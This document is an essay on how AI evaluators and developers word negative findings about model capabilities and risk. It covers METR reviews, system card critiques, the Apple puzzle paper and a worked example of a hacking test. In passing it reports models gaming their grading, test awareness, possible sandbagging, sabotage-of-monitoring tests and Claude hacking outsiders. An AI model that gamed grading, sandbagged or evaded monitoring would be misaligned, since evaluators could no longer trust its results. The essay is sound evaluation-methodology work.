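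Weaker arguments can add up to a stronger one if they are independent. If a reader starts from even odds and each argument alone would reduce the probability to 30 percent, four independent arguments would reduce it to about 3 percent. If all four fail for the same reason, the probability stays much closer to 30 percent. A model that recognises when Anthropic is testing it could undermine several arguments at once, and Anthropic lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

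In its October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google said the model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. This is evidence about what the model tends to do, but it doesn't set an upper bound on how well the model could sabotage monitoring if it tried.

### Do the published results support the conclusions?

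Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, a website about AI companies' safety practices, argued in 2025 that the companies' evaluation reports mostly don't support their claims. His main complaint was that companies publish scores and a conclusion without explaining how the scores led to the conclusion.

One of his examples is OpenAI's o3. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which was its threshold for High capability. It reported results from four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. o3 scored so well on one that OpenAI described the test as reaching saturation, and it matched or substantially beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI did not explain why it thought the model was still below High, or what score would have led it to conclude otherwise.

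Stein-Perlman thought these results seemed to suggest a dangerous ability and certainly didn't rule one out. The first point is weaker than the second, because good answers to written questions may not help a novice much in a laboratory, as the Active Site trial later suggested. But a test that the model passes can't be evidence that it lacks the ability, so OpenAI's conclusion needed other support.

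His other example is Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic repeatedly pointed out that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, but it could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold, so the comparison does not show that Sonnet 4 was safe. Anthropic listed thresholds for many of its tests but mostly did not explain what they meant or which tests its conclusion depended on. When it released the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it called one set of biology questions saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger. It later reported that the Claude 4 models were below the threshold on the same test and did not repeat the warning.

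Both companies later stopped relying on the kind of claim he disputed, though probably for their own reasons. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent and then GPT-5 as High, and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5, the successor to Sonnet 4, with the stricter safeguards. These decisions made the missing explanations less important but did not provide them.

Google DeepMind gave a model one attempt at each task in a test of AI research and reported a score of about 0.15. When it recalculated the score to allow several attempts, the result was about 0.72, so any conclusion based on the first score would have needed rechecking. Stein-Perlman considers several attempts the better measure for this kind of work, because a user can often pick the best of several outputs.

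He acknowledged that he had picked his examples of weak elicitation selectively, because companies publish too little for a systematic study. He did not think Meta's model had dangerous hacking abilities, but he thought Meta's reasoning was wrong because its tests had used very poor elicitation.

### How evaluators word their own findings

Outside evaluators do not have to decide whether to release a model, so they can more easily leave a question open. In January 2025, METR reported that it had found no significant evidence of dangerous abilities in preliminary tests of OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but that it could not establish robust bounds on what the models could do. A reader who saw only the first half of that statement would have been more reassured than METR intended.

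By June 2026, METR was more confident about risk, though not always about capability. In a progress report, METR (2026) wrote that deeper access to companies had let it put bounds on risk without the caveats that its earlier projects needed. Its evidence on capabilities included eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure. METR also considered what AI systems had done in the real world and "noteworthy absences of evidence". Such an absence is evidence that AI systems lack an ability only if people would probably have noticed the ability.

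In the same month, METR judged Claude Mythos 5 "likely unable" to fully and reliably automate long research projects, although its tests had set no upper bound. METR added that a more confident assessment would take more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

The AI Security Institute keeps its claims close to what it tested. In its December 2026 report on the Zero Energy network, it wrote that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and listed the conditions that had made the break-ins easier. Neither the successful break-ins nor GPT-5.6 Sol's failure shows what the models would do against a company whose security staff were watching.

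### When the evaluator agrees with the conclusion but not the argument

METR also reviews developers' risk reports, and this can change the reports themselves. For Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage, METR (2025) read several drafts and obtained further non-public evidence, and both the report and the review went through several revisions. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's claims about the risk of AI automating research. METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. It expected Anthropic to update the public version, so it published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences between them. Readers could then see what the first argument had lacked, which they can't do when only the final versions are public.

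In October 2026, METR reviewed the misalignment part of Anthropic's August risk report, which claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July. The reviewers, Jurkovic and colleagues, agreed as their best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples that the company had left out of the public version.

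Anthropic and METR both called the risk "low", but for different reasons, and the reason affects how long the claim lasts. Risk that is low because the safeguards work may stay low when a stronger model arrives, but if it is low because the models are too weak, each new model weakens the argument. METR's judgement about capabilities was also uncertain, because the review was fairly lightweight and covered Mythos 5, for which METR had no upper bound from its own tests.

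Two weeks later, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers a different part of the same report. This time, METR had extensive access to non-public data. It again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it "plausible" that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research by mid-July.

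These two judgements are compatible, since an early warning threshold is meant to come before serious danger. But "the risk is low" is a poor substitute for "the model is below the threshold", and a company that reports only the first can leave readers thinking it has also established the second. In a companion assessment, METR noted that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. "Plausible" may therefore have been the strongest word the evidence allowed.

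### What pushes the wording either way

A developer's most obvious incentive is to report that a model is "below the threshold", because it can then release the model sooner and with fewer safeguards. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, writes that competition pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety because falling behind is too damaging. Benton was about to join METR, so he was hardly neutral, but he had seen the pressure from inside Anthropic.

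Developers may also word their claims differently for different audiences. According to Nathan Calvin, whose criticisms of the company Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic told Congress that incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked this back, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled it better. In its system card, Anthropic cited what appear to be the same incidents as a reason to raise its estimate of the risk.

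Developers also have reasons to choose "cannot rule it out". The claim takes much less evidence than an upper bound, and a later discovery can't easily prove it wrong. It may even help to sell the model, since a model that might be dangerous sounds powerful. But the safeguards that follow are expensive, so a wish for publicity probably doesn't fully explain the choice. Amodei lists strong biological safeguards among the steps that cost Anthropic most commercially, and says that the company adopted them because of worrying results in its uplift trials.

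A developer that has already added safeguards as a precaution has little reason to find out whether it needed them. OpenAI applied its safeguards for High capability to GPT-5 without having to establish what the model could do for a novice. This was probably the right choice for GPT-5, but it did not help anyone judge the next model or decide when the safeguards could be relaxed.

Developers keep using vague wording partly because nobody can check it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders could cleanly verify or falsify. A claim that a risk is "low", with no number or range, is hard to prove wrong, while explaining the reasoning behind a claim exposes a developer to more criticism. All five reviews of companies' risk reports that METR listed between October 2025 and November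 2026 were of Anthropic's reports. Anthropic received more public criticism of its arguments partly because it had published more of them, which gives other companies a reason to publish only their conclusions.

Evaluators have their own incentives. They need developers to give them access again, which could make them soften a criticism. They also raise money to study catastrophic risks (METR reported commitments of about $71 million over six months in 2026), and they are more likely to get it when people worry about those risks. METR's October review is some evidence that access did not lead to a favourable verdict, since Anthropic could have vetoed the review and METR still called the company's argument far from adequate.

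## How do journalists, policymakers and the public read these findings?

Most people learn of a negative finding from an abstract, a headline or someone's summary, and few read the methods section. These short accounts rarely have room for the model's version, the test date and the tools it could use. Without this information, readers can easily take "this model failed in our test" to mean "AI cannot do this". Researchers often leave these details out of their own abstracts, so the problem can start before any journalist reports the finding.

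### What abstracts leave out

The broadest evidence comes from an audit by Gringras and Salahshoor, which also led to their VERSIO-AI checklist. They searched for papers on language models dated from January 2022 to April 2026, found 112,303 records, and kept the 18,574 that tested named models on applied tasks in fields such as medicine, law and education.

One study measured how far the best model in each paper was behind the best public model at the time of testing. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks and puts GPT-5 at 150. Among the 12,668 papers that could be scored, the median gap was 10.45 points, compared with 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The best public models improved by about 12.5 points a year, so the median paper was about ten months behind when the test was run. The gap also grew by 4.07 points a year,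 because the models researchers tested improved only about two-thirds as fast as the best public models.

The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. Only 18.4 percent of the full texts stated when the test took place, so for most papers Gringras and Salahshoor assumed it took place 180 days before publication. If they assume a year instead, the median gap falls to 3.83 points, and if they assume no delay, it rises to 14.84. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model on the scale, the median gap was 3.52 points, or between three and four months. It may be smaller because authors who give dates also choose newer models, or because 180 days is too short a guess for the other papers.

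Vague model names add to the problem. The audit counted 810 of the 8,775 papers from 2025 as testing nothing newer than GPT-3.5, but only 174 of those named GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Most of the others named only "ChatGPT", which could have meant a much better model by then. When Gringras and Salahshoor interpreted "ChatGPT" according to the date, the overall median gap fell only slightly, to 9.01 points.

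An estimated 52.5 percent of abstracts drew a conclusion about AI or language models in general, rather than about the models tested. The odds of an abstract doing this rose by about 23 percent with each year of publication. Among abstracts on models with a reasoning mode, only 2.2 percent stated whether it was on. Readers often can't find this in the paper either, since only 21.2 percent of the full texts stated it.

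Gringras and Salahshoor found three problems together in 8.9 percent of the papers they could assess in medicine, law, education and scientific reasoning. The model was at least 12 points behind, the paper used a basic set-up or left out important settings, and the abstract generalised about AI without any comparison with people. Under a looser definition of the last problem, the share was 36.8 percent.

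An AI model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, selected the papers and did most of the coding. Gringras and Salahshoor checked its work by labelling a sample of abstracts themselves, and the final comparison covered 231 papers. The AI had found about three-quarters of the general conclusions and wrongly flagged about 5 percent of the other abstracts. Its raw count of a little over 40 percent was therefore too low, and correcting for these errors gives the 52.5 percent. The check isn't fully independent of AI, because a language model settled the two coders' disagreements under the direction of one of them. The estimate is 50.2 percent with only one coder's labels and 58.6 percent with only the other's, so "about half" is a safe summary.

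Gringras and Salahshoor predicted that papers with negative conclusions would lag further behind than papers with positive ones, but found no evidence of this. The negative papers' gap was 0.29 points smaller, with a 95 percent interval from 0.79 smaller to 0.20 larger. A claim like "AI shows promise in tutoring" is therefore about as likely to rest on an outdated model as "AI fails at diagnosis". But the lag weakens the negative claim more, because newer models can usually do what an old model could, whereas an old model's failure is weak evidence about newer ones.

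A gap between the tested models and the frontier does not make a finding false, as Gringras and Salahshoor note. They reran none of the tests, and some of today's best models might fail the same tasks.

### Apple's puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Apple researchers, tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle. These models, which included o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write out their thinking before they answer. In one puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models had no tools and had to list every move. They began to fail at seven or eight disks, and their accuracy was close to zero with a few more.

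Journalists covered the paper within days. The Guardian's headline, *Advanced AI suffers ‘complete accuracy collapse’ in face of complex problems* (2025), doesn't mention puzzles. MacRumors' *Apple Research Questions AI Reasoning Models Just Days Before WWDC* (2025) said the results suggested the systems were not reasoning at all. Information Age was more careful and referred to "complex puzzles and problems" in its first sentence.

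| Where | Wording | What a reader cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Limitations section of the paper | The puzzles are "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks" | How the models would do on other tasks |
| Abstract | "complete accuracy collapse beyond certain complexities" | Which models, and that they had no tools |
| The Guardian, headline | Collapse "in face of complex problems" | Also that the problems were puzzles |
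| MacRumors | The systems "aren't truly reasoning at all" | Also that the models solved the easier puzzles |

The journalists' coverage went only a little further than the paper itself. Its title called the models' thinking an illusion, and its conclusion suggested that current approaches may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". Willison (2025), in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, was less impressed and saw it as a more thorough version of the trick questions that already exposed failings in language models.

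The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), came on 10 June and pointed out that some of the puzzles were impossible. In River Crossing, pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. Six or more pairs cannot all cross in a boat that holds three people, but Shojaee and colleagues had scored the models as failing these puzzles. A positive control would have exposed the mistake, since no solver could have passed.

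Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of room to write the answer, but this explains less of the failure. At about 10 tokens per move, a 12-disk solution takes roughly 41,000 tokens, which fits within the 64,000-token limit, and the models were failing well before 12 disks. In a small preliminary test by Lawsen, several models correctly wrote a short program to print the moves for 15 disks. Writing a program is a different task from carrying out the moves, so both results can be right.

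According to The Decoder, Lawsen wrote the reply as a joke, largely with Claude Opus, and knew it contained errors. It went viral, and many people who missed this context took it as a serious rebuttal. The original finding had also reached readers without its context.

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, but they defended the main result. The Tower of Hanoi with eight disks takes 255 moves, and a model's first mistake typically came around move 40, long before it could have run out of space. In River Crossing, most models were already failing at three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

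Later tests supported part of each side's case. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so that length was no longer an obstacle. The model still struggled at around eight disks. But it solved River Crossing with 100 pairs when the boat held four. It did worst with five pairs and a boat that held three, so the number of pairs was a poor measure of difficulty.

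*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, November 2025) reports completing the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. The researchers used a separate model call for each move and repeated it until one answer was several votes ahead. A model that gets each move right 99 percent of the time will complete 255 moves without a mistake only about 8 percent of the time, but voting can make the error rate per move tiny. Fairly small models without a reasoning mode were good enough. The researchers had split the task into single moves themselves, so the result does not show that a model would have found the method unaided.

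The narrow finding, that those models made mistakes in long sequences of moves when working alone and without tools, has therefore held up fairly well. The claim that AI cannot solve such puzzles was overturned in less than six months, and the results never showed that the models were not reasoning at all. Most of the corrections appeared in an appendix and in technical papers, which people who remember the headlines have probably never seen.

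### The developers who worked more slowly with AI

METR's 2025 trial measured how much AI helped particular users, rather than what a model could do alone. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) gave 16 developers a total of 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly chose the tasks on which the developers could use AI. The developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, although the developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent and afterwards believed it had done so by 20 percent.

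METR (2025) later described how it worded its main chart, which it expected many people to see without reading anything else. It considered "Developers Overestimate Speedup", which had stronger evidence and seemed more likely to hold in other settings. METR decided this would underplay a real result, partly because the slowdown was in some tension with its own research on how quickly AI was improving. It instead started from "AI Slows Down Developers" and added as much context as would fit in the title and subtitle, including the developers' experience, the size of the projects, and the number of people and tasks.

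This was a good decision, but it could not control how people retold the result. Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* (2026) described the finding as "developers who used AI tools were 20% slower" and added that it had been "all over the place". This summary left out the developers' experience and the date of the tools. The blogger had only just come across the follow-up that METR published in February.

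The follow-up, by METR (2026), began in August 2025 with newer tools:

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, 16 people | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Follow-up, 10 of the same people | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Follow-up, 47 new people | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR considered the new figures unreliable. It had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and some developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided problems that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. The study therefore missed many of the tasks AI would have helped with most, so the true benefit was probably larger than the estimates. METR thought developers were likely faster with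 AI by early 2026, but called its data "only very weak evidence" about how much faster.

*METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) describes posts claiming that the new research showed an 18 percent boost in productivity. This claim uses the larger of two uncertain estimates and omits its confidence interval, which includes zero. It also gets the arithmetic wrong, because someone who needs 18 percent less time per task can do about 22 percent more tasks in the same time.

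METR's own summary also made a stronger claim than its full post. In a progress report, METR (2026) wrote that the new data "suggests that more recent AI models cause material acceleration". It then warned that the method had become unreliable, but a reader who quoted only the first sentence would leave out this warning.

In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that respondents typically thought AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group, and METR suspects they had in mind the earlier trial, which found that developers misjudge how much AI helps them.

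A trial finding that AI speeds programmers up and another finding that it slows them down can both be right, because they tested different people, tools and tasks. Readers who see only the headlines could mistake the results for a contradiction. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial with 96 Google engineers, who finished a complex task about 21 percent faster with AI, though the confidence interval was wide. They warned against assuming that a result for Google's internal tools in the summer of 2024 would apply to other tools or later dates.

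### Good news loses its context too

Many people had earlier taken METR's time horizons to describe all kinds of work, and METR wrote the chart's title with this in mind. It was confident only about software tasks that a computer could score, and it wished it had made this clearer in its blog post.

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, puts more of the blame on METR, whose summaries referred to "the length of tasks AI agents can complete" without saying what kind of tasks. In the original paper, no model succeeded more than 30 percent of the time on the half of the tasks most like messy real work. Witkin's objection to the wording is fair, but his conclusion that we can learn almost nothing from the graph goes too far, since the growth rate barely changed when ErnestScribbler reanalysed the data.

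Readers can also miss the uncertainty in a result. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, thinks the 12-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 did a lot to create the impression that progress was accelerating. Readers had to hover over the dot on METR's chart to see how wide the uncertainty interval was.

### What policymakers and the public take from the words

Gringras and Salahshoor worry that a policy adviser will hear "LLMs struggle with legal reasoning" and not know which model that refers to. The adviser could copy an abstract accurately and still pass on a claim with no model or date. But their audit did not trace any citations into policy documents, so it cannot show how often this happens. Their example of a GPT-4o mini study that becomes the headline "AI fails at clinical diagnosis" is hypothetical. In a real case, RAND's newsletter on its 2024 biological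 weapons study claimed much more than the report did. RAND advises governments, so some of the newsletter's readers may well have been officials.

Research on how wording affects readers comes mostly from other fields. In 2014, Petroc Sumner and colleagues compared 462 press releases about health research from 20 British universities with the original papers and the resulting news stories. A third of the releases made stronger causal claims than the papers did. When a release exaggerated, 81 percent of the news stories did too, compared with 18 percent when it didn't. The study was observational, so it does not prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news. It also found little sign that exaggerated releases got more coverage.

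Jasmine DeJesus and colleagues, who studied psychology papers, reported in 2019 that readers judged findings to be more important when they were stated as general truths than when they were limited to the people studied. If the same is true of AI, a researcher who writes "GPT-4o failed" instead of "AI fails" may get less attention for the same result.

Evaluators might also fear that admitting uncertainty will make readers trust them less. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in 2020 in five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Readers saw facts on subjects such as unemployment and migration, with or without a statement of uncertainty. Giving a numerical range reduced their trust only slightly, while vague verbal statements reduced it more. None of these three studies used findings about AI. People may react differently when a company reports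 on its own product, because they could see a wide range as either caution or evasion.

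## What does a well-worded negative finding look like?

Suppose the evaluator expands the invented test to 40 simulated company networks. The model, Larch 3, makes ten attempts at each network and never reaches a payroll file. Its developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that would let a computer science graduate with $10,000 and a month break into at least one in ten networks like these. Someone in the press office drafts a headline:

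> AI cannot hack company networks, tests show

Before the evaluator can fix the wording, she has to decide how much evidence she has.

### 40 trials or 400?

The zero-success formula gives a 95 percent upper bound of about 0.75 percent for 400 independent attempts and 7.2 percent for 40. The 7.2 percent bound is the right one for a claim about company networks, because attempts at the same network tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose Larch 3 could reliably break into 5 percent of such networks and never into the others. A random sample of 40 would include no vulnerable networks about 13 percent of the time, and all 400 attempts would then fail. A published bound of 0.75 percent would be almost seven times too low.

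The 7.2 percent is an upper bound on the share of such networks that Larch 3 would break into at least once in ten attempts with the same set-up. It is also an upper bound on the average success rate per attempt, because that rate can't be higher than the share.

With the wrong unit, the result would look 13 times lower than the developer's one-in-ten threshold. The correct bound is only just below the threshold, and would have risen to 11.3 percent with a single success. The evaluator therefore registered, before the test, a rule that she would report Larch 3 as below the threshold only if it failed on every network.

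Even 40 may be too high a count, since five designers built eight networks each and may have reused ideas. METR's roughly 230 tasks similarly belong to about 80 families, so METR resamples whole families first when it calculates its intervals.

### Improving the sentence

The headline should name the model and the date, and replace "cannot" with what happened:

> Larch 3 did not hack any company networks in October 2026

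This is true, but it reads as if someone had let the model loose on real companies. Adding the conditions turns it into a proper test result:

> In October 2026, Larch 3 did not break into any of 40 simulated company networks in ten attempts at each, with a command line and up to 10 million tokens per attempt.

One sentence can't hold the full list of conditions, so the evaluator keeps those that may have held the model back, such as the token budget. Conditions that made the test easier can wait for the technical section. For example, nobody was defending these networks, which makes the failures stronger evidence of a limit. Next comes the bound:

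> With this set-up, the result is consistent with a model that can break into up to 7.2 percent of such networks within ten attempts (95 percent upper bound).

The words "up to" can lead readers to the opposite mistake. A newspaper could report this sentence as "AI could hack one in 14 companies", although Larch 3 hacked none. Printing "0 of 40" beside the bound makes that misreading less likely.

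The developer's threshold is about the graduate, so it needs a user claim. Three specialists stood in for her and spent six weeks on elicitation. If the specialists could get as much out of the model as she could, and that was enough to break into one in ten networks, all 40 networks would still hold out 1.5 percent of the time. The evaluator also sees a 15 percent chance that the specialists missed something the graduate would have found. Together, these give the test about a 16.3 percent chance of missing the ability. Before the test she put the probability of the ability at 30 percent, based on earlier models, so Bayes' rule gives:

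0.30 × 0.163 / (0.30 × 0.163 + 0.70) = 6.5%

The 15 percent is a judgement. A stronger model broke into 29 of the 40 networks with the same prompts and tools, so the test worked, but one positive control can't show how often it would work for other models. If she had started at 50 percent and put the chance of weak elicitation at 30 percent, the answer would be 24 percent. She rounds both figures up and puts her main unchecked premise in the same sentence:

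> Assuming Larch 3 was not sandbagging, we estimate a 7 percent chance that a computer science graduate with $10,000 and a month could use it to break into at least one in ten networks like these, though the chance could plausibly be as high as 25 percent. We are only moderately confident in this estimate because we had just one positive control.

The claim also needs a safety margin. Each break-in takes 12 steps, and Larch 3's best attempt completed seven. When the evaluator reran a year-old model with this year's scaffold, it got two steps further than it had originally. At that rate Larch 3 would gain about one step in six months, which leaves it four short. Gains can come in jumps, though, so she adds some events that would end the claim early:

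> This finding covers only the model version of 1 October 2026 and expires on 16 April 2027. We will retest before then if a new scaffold lets a comparable model get two steps further on these networks, or if anyone reports a break-in. The finding expires immediately if the developer changes the model or publishes its weights.

### The same finding at three lengths

The headline becomes:

> Larch 3 broke into none of 40 simulated company networks in October 2026 test

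Even the headline must keep the model's name, the date, the past tense and the word "simulated". It can omit the bound, the probability and the premises, because its claim no longer depends on them. A short version may claim less than the full report, but not more. If the press office wants to write "too weak to be dangerous", it must also restore the probability and the sandbagging assumption.

The summary has room for both:

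> Larch 3 (version of 1 October 2026) broke into none of 40 simulated company networks, in ten attempts at each. This result is consistent with the model being able to break into up to 7.2 percent of such networks. Assuming the model was not sandbagging, we estimate a 7 percent chance, and plausibly as much as 25 percent, that a computer science graduate with $10,000 and a month could use it to break into at least one in ten such networks. Our confidence is moderate because we had only one positive control. The finding does not cover later versions and expires on 16 April 2027, or earlier if better tools appear.

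*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes a form for papers at a large AI conference that is also useful for the technical section. Authors would list every safety claim with its scope, the evidence needed to check it and who may see that evidence. The scope covers the version tested, the test environment, the components in use and the remaining uncertainty. McCaslin and colleagues add three items that are easy to forget: a forecast of how performance might improve over the next three to six months (12 to 24 if the weights will be public), how long the safety team had to consider the results before release, and any notable disagreements.

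| Item | Entry for Larch 3 |
|---|---|
| System | Version of 1 October 2026, with refusal training removed |
| Test | 40 simulated networks from five designers, no active defenders, 5–16 October 2026 |
| Set-up | Command line, named open-source scaffold, highest reasoning setting, 10 million tokens per attempt |
| Elicitation | Three specialists for six weeks, tuning on 12 other networks; no gains in the last two weeks |
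| Result | 0 of 40 networks (0 of 400 attempts); best attempt completed 7 of 12 steps |
| Upper bound | 7.2% of networks at 95% confidence, with the network as the unit |
| Positive control | A stronger model broke into 29 of 40 |
| Probability for the graduate | 7%, plausibly up to 25%; 30% before the test |
| Premises | No sandbagging; the networks resemble those of real small companies; the designers' networks differ enough to count separately |
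| What would have changed the conclusion | A success on any network (registered on 1 October) |
| Forecast | About one more step by April 2027 from better elicitation |
| Review | Nine days before release; one of five reviewers put the probability at 20% |
| Expiry | 16 April 2027, or on any of the listed events |

Someone who did not write the text should check it. Vishwarupe and colleagues give a sample entry in which a training method "reduces" a model's refusal rate from 71 to 94 percent, which is an increase. Readers can easily spot the mistake because the entry includes the figures, but they would have missed it if the entry had said only "substantially reduces refusals."

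### Does so much hedging tell readers anything?

A sceptic could say that the summary contains more qualifications than findings, and that all the qualifications protect the company legally. Some evidence suggests that safety researchers hedge without conveying much. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, found a substantial discussion of limitations in nine of ten papers. But in a separate audit of eight papers, scores were close to zero for structured accounts of uncertainty, such as a list of assumptions with a statement of the remaining risk. Both samples are tiny, and Navaie was the only coder for the first.

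Hedges like "results may not generalise" and "AI is developing rapidly" would fit any report, so a reader learns nothing from them about this one. An evaluator should keep a qualifier only if it could have been false and a reader might act differently without it, as with "We had only one positive control".

Evaluators should also drop hedges that their evidence doesn't call for. For harms at a 1 percent rate, a clean AdvBench run can support a tenfold shift in the odds, which Kaur calls "stronger than anything current system cards assert".

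Vague hedges give legal cover because no later event can contradict them, while specific hedges give much less. If another team used the same set-up and broke into ten of the 40 networks, everyone could see that something was wrong with the Larch 3 result.

The law may encourage silence more than it encourages hedging. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) lists lower legal and reputational risk among the advantages of publishing nothing from an outside review. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) thought that without liability protection, companies and others may have strong reasons to suppress information about risks. They suggested safe harbours, rules that protect people who disclose such information. A safe harbour for honest mistakes in specific, dated claims would encourage better wording, as long as it did not also protect vague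 reassurance.

### Overstating the danger has costs too

An evaluator who fears being wrong could simply write "we cannot rule out that Larch 3 can hack companies". The sentence is true, but it could lead the developer to add filters that block legitimate security testers, or to delay a useful product. Readers will also stop paying attention if evaluators write it about every model. McCaslin and colleagues want good reporting to help governments avoid both too much caution and too little.

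How much caution is excessive depends on how bad a missed danger is compared with a needless delay. Under Kaur's decision rule, a developer that considers a missed danger 100 times as bad should hold Larch 3 back at 6.5 percent, while one that considers it five times as bad can go ahead. At 25 percent, the top of the range, both should wait.

### What to publish when the methods are sensitive

A full account of elicitation could help people misuse the model. An attacker could use a prompt that gets around its refusals, or a scaffold that takes it from step five to step seven of a task. Negative findings are easier to publish than most because many of the methods they describe did not work, but those that partly worked still need care.

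*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a test of how well AI systems resist trick prompts, treats every disclosure as irreversible, because nobody can take back a published result. Its developers judged each item by the worst harm it could realistically cause. They published each system's overall grade but withheld its results for particular hazards and types of attack. But child-safety experts advised that system-level results in their field would help organisations that respond to child sexual exploitation. The developers expect to publish those results in future, with margins of error.

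For Larch 3, the evaluator might divide the material like this:

| Material | Who sees it in full | What everyone else learns |
|---|---|---|
| Version, dates, budgets, staff hours, counts and bound | Everyone | Everything |
| Two example networks and the scoring code | Everyone | Everything |
| The other 38 networks | Trusted reviewers, partly to keep them out of training data | How the designers built them |
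| Method for removing refusals | Trusted reviewers | That it worked, and how many refusals remained |
| Best prompts and changes to the scaffold | Trusted reviewers | The type of change and how many steps it added |
| Transcripts | Trusted reviewers | How many steps each attempt completed, but not where the model got stuck |

The last row matters because someone who knows which step stopped the model also knows where to supply human help.

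Trusted reviewers could come from a government institute or an independent evaluator, and the report should include a statement from them. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that seeing a company's internal evaluation results helps outsiders check its safety claims, but adds work and security risks. Knowing how the company has configured the model also helps them tell whether it lacks an ability or is following a safety instruction. If even confidential review is impossible, Vishwarupe and colleagues would require a narrower claim. The result could still appear as background, but not as support for a "below threshold" finding.

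Secrecy can also hide embarrassing results. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes limits on redaction that would let a developer remove security-sensitive or commercially confidential material, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. Dario Amodei has proposed something similar. Navaie goes further and wants a named committee, with at least one independent member, to sign each restriction. A public log would record what kind of material the committee withheld and when it would reconsider. That is a lot of procedure for one prompt, but it is reasonable for a result that decides whether a developer releases a model.

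An evaluator who leaves details out of a negative finding should at least tell readers that something is missing. *Publish Your Threat Models! The benefits far outweigh the dangers* (2025), a paper on software security, recommends mentioning a secret defence without giving its details. It adds that after publication, reviewers or the public can point out threats the authors missed. Outsiders may likewise suggest an elicitation method that the evaluator never tried.

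### Correcting and retiring a claim

METR keeps a dated log of changes on its time-horizon page. The entry for 3 March 2026 reads: "Corrected a regularization mistake that affected our measurements." METR should have been choosing, for each model, the horizon and slope that made the observed results most probable. By mistake, it had instead maximised:

10 × (log of that probability) − (slope)²

The subtracted term penalises steep curves, so every curve came out slightly too shallow. This tended to raise the 50 percent horizons of strong models and lower those of weak ones. METR replaced the 10 with 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible, and recent models' horizons fell by up to 20 percent.

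The log entry does not list which figures changed or by how much. Claude Opus 4.6 had been on the page for only 11 days, and anyone who had quoted its horizon in that time needed to know. METR explained the details in a separate post on 20 March. It acknowledged there that one clear mistake raises the worry that there are others, and it tested a range of other curves and assumptions, most of which gave results within the published intervals.

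The page has other features worth copying. METR keeps the original version of its results beside the current one and publishes its code and raw data. It also lists some recent models it has not measured, so that readers don't take a missing result as a sign that a model is weak. In May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable but left them on the page.

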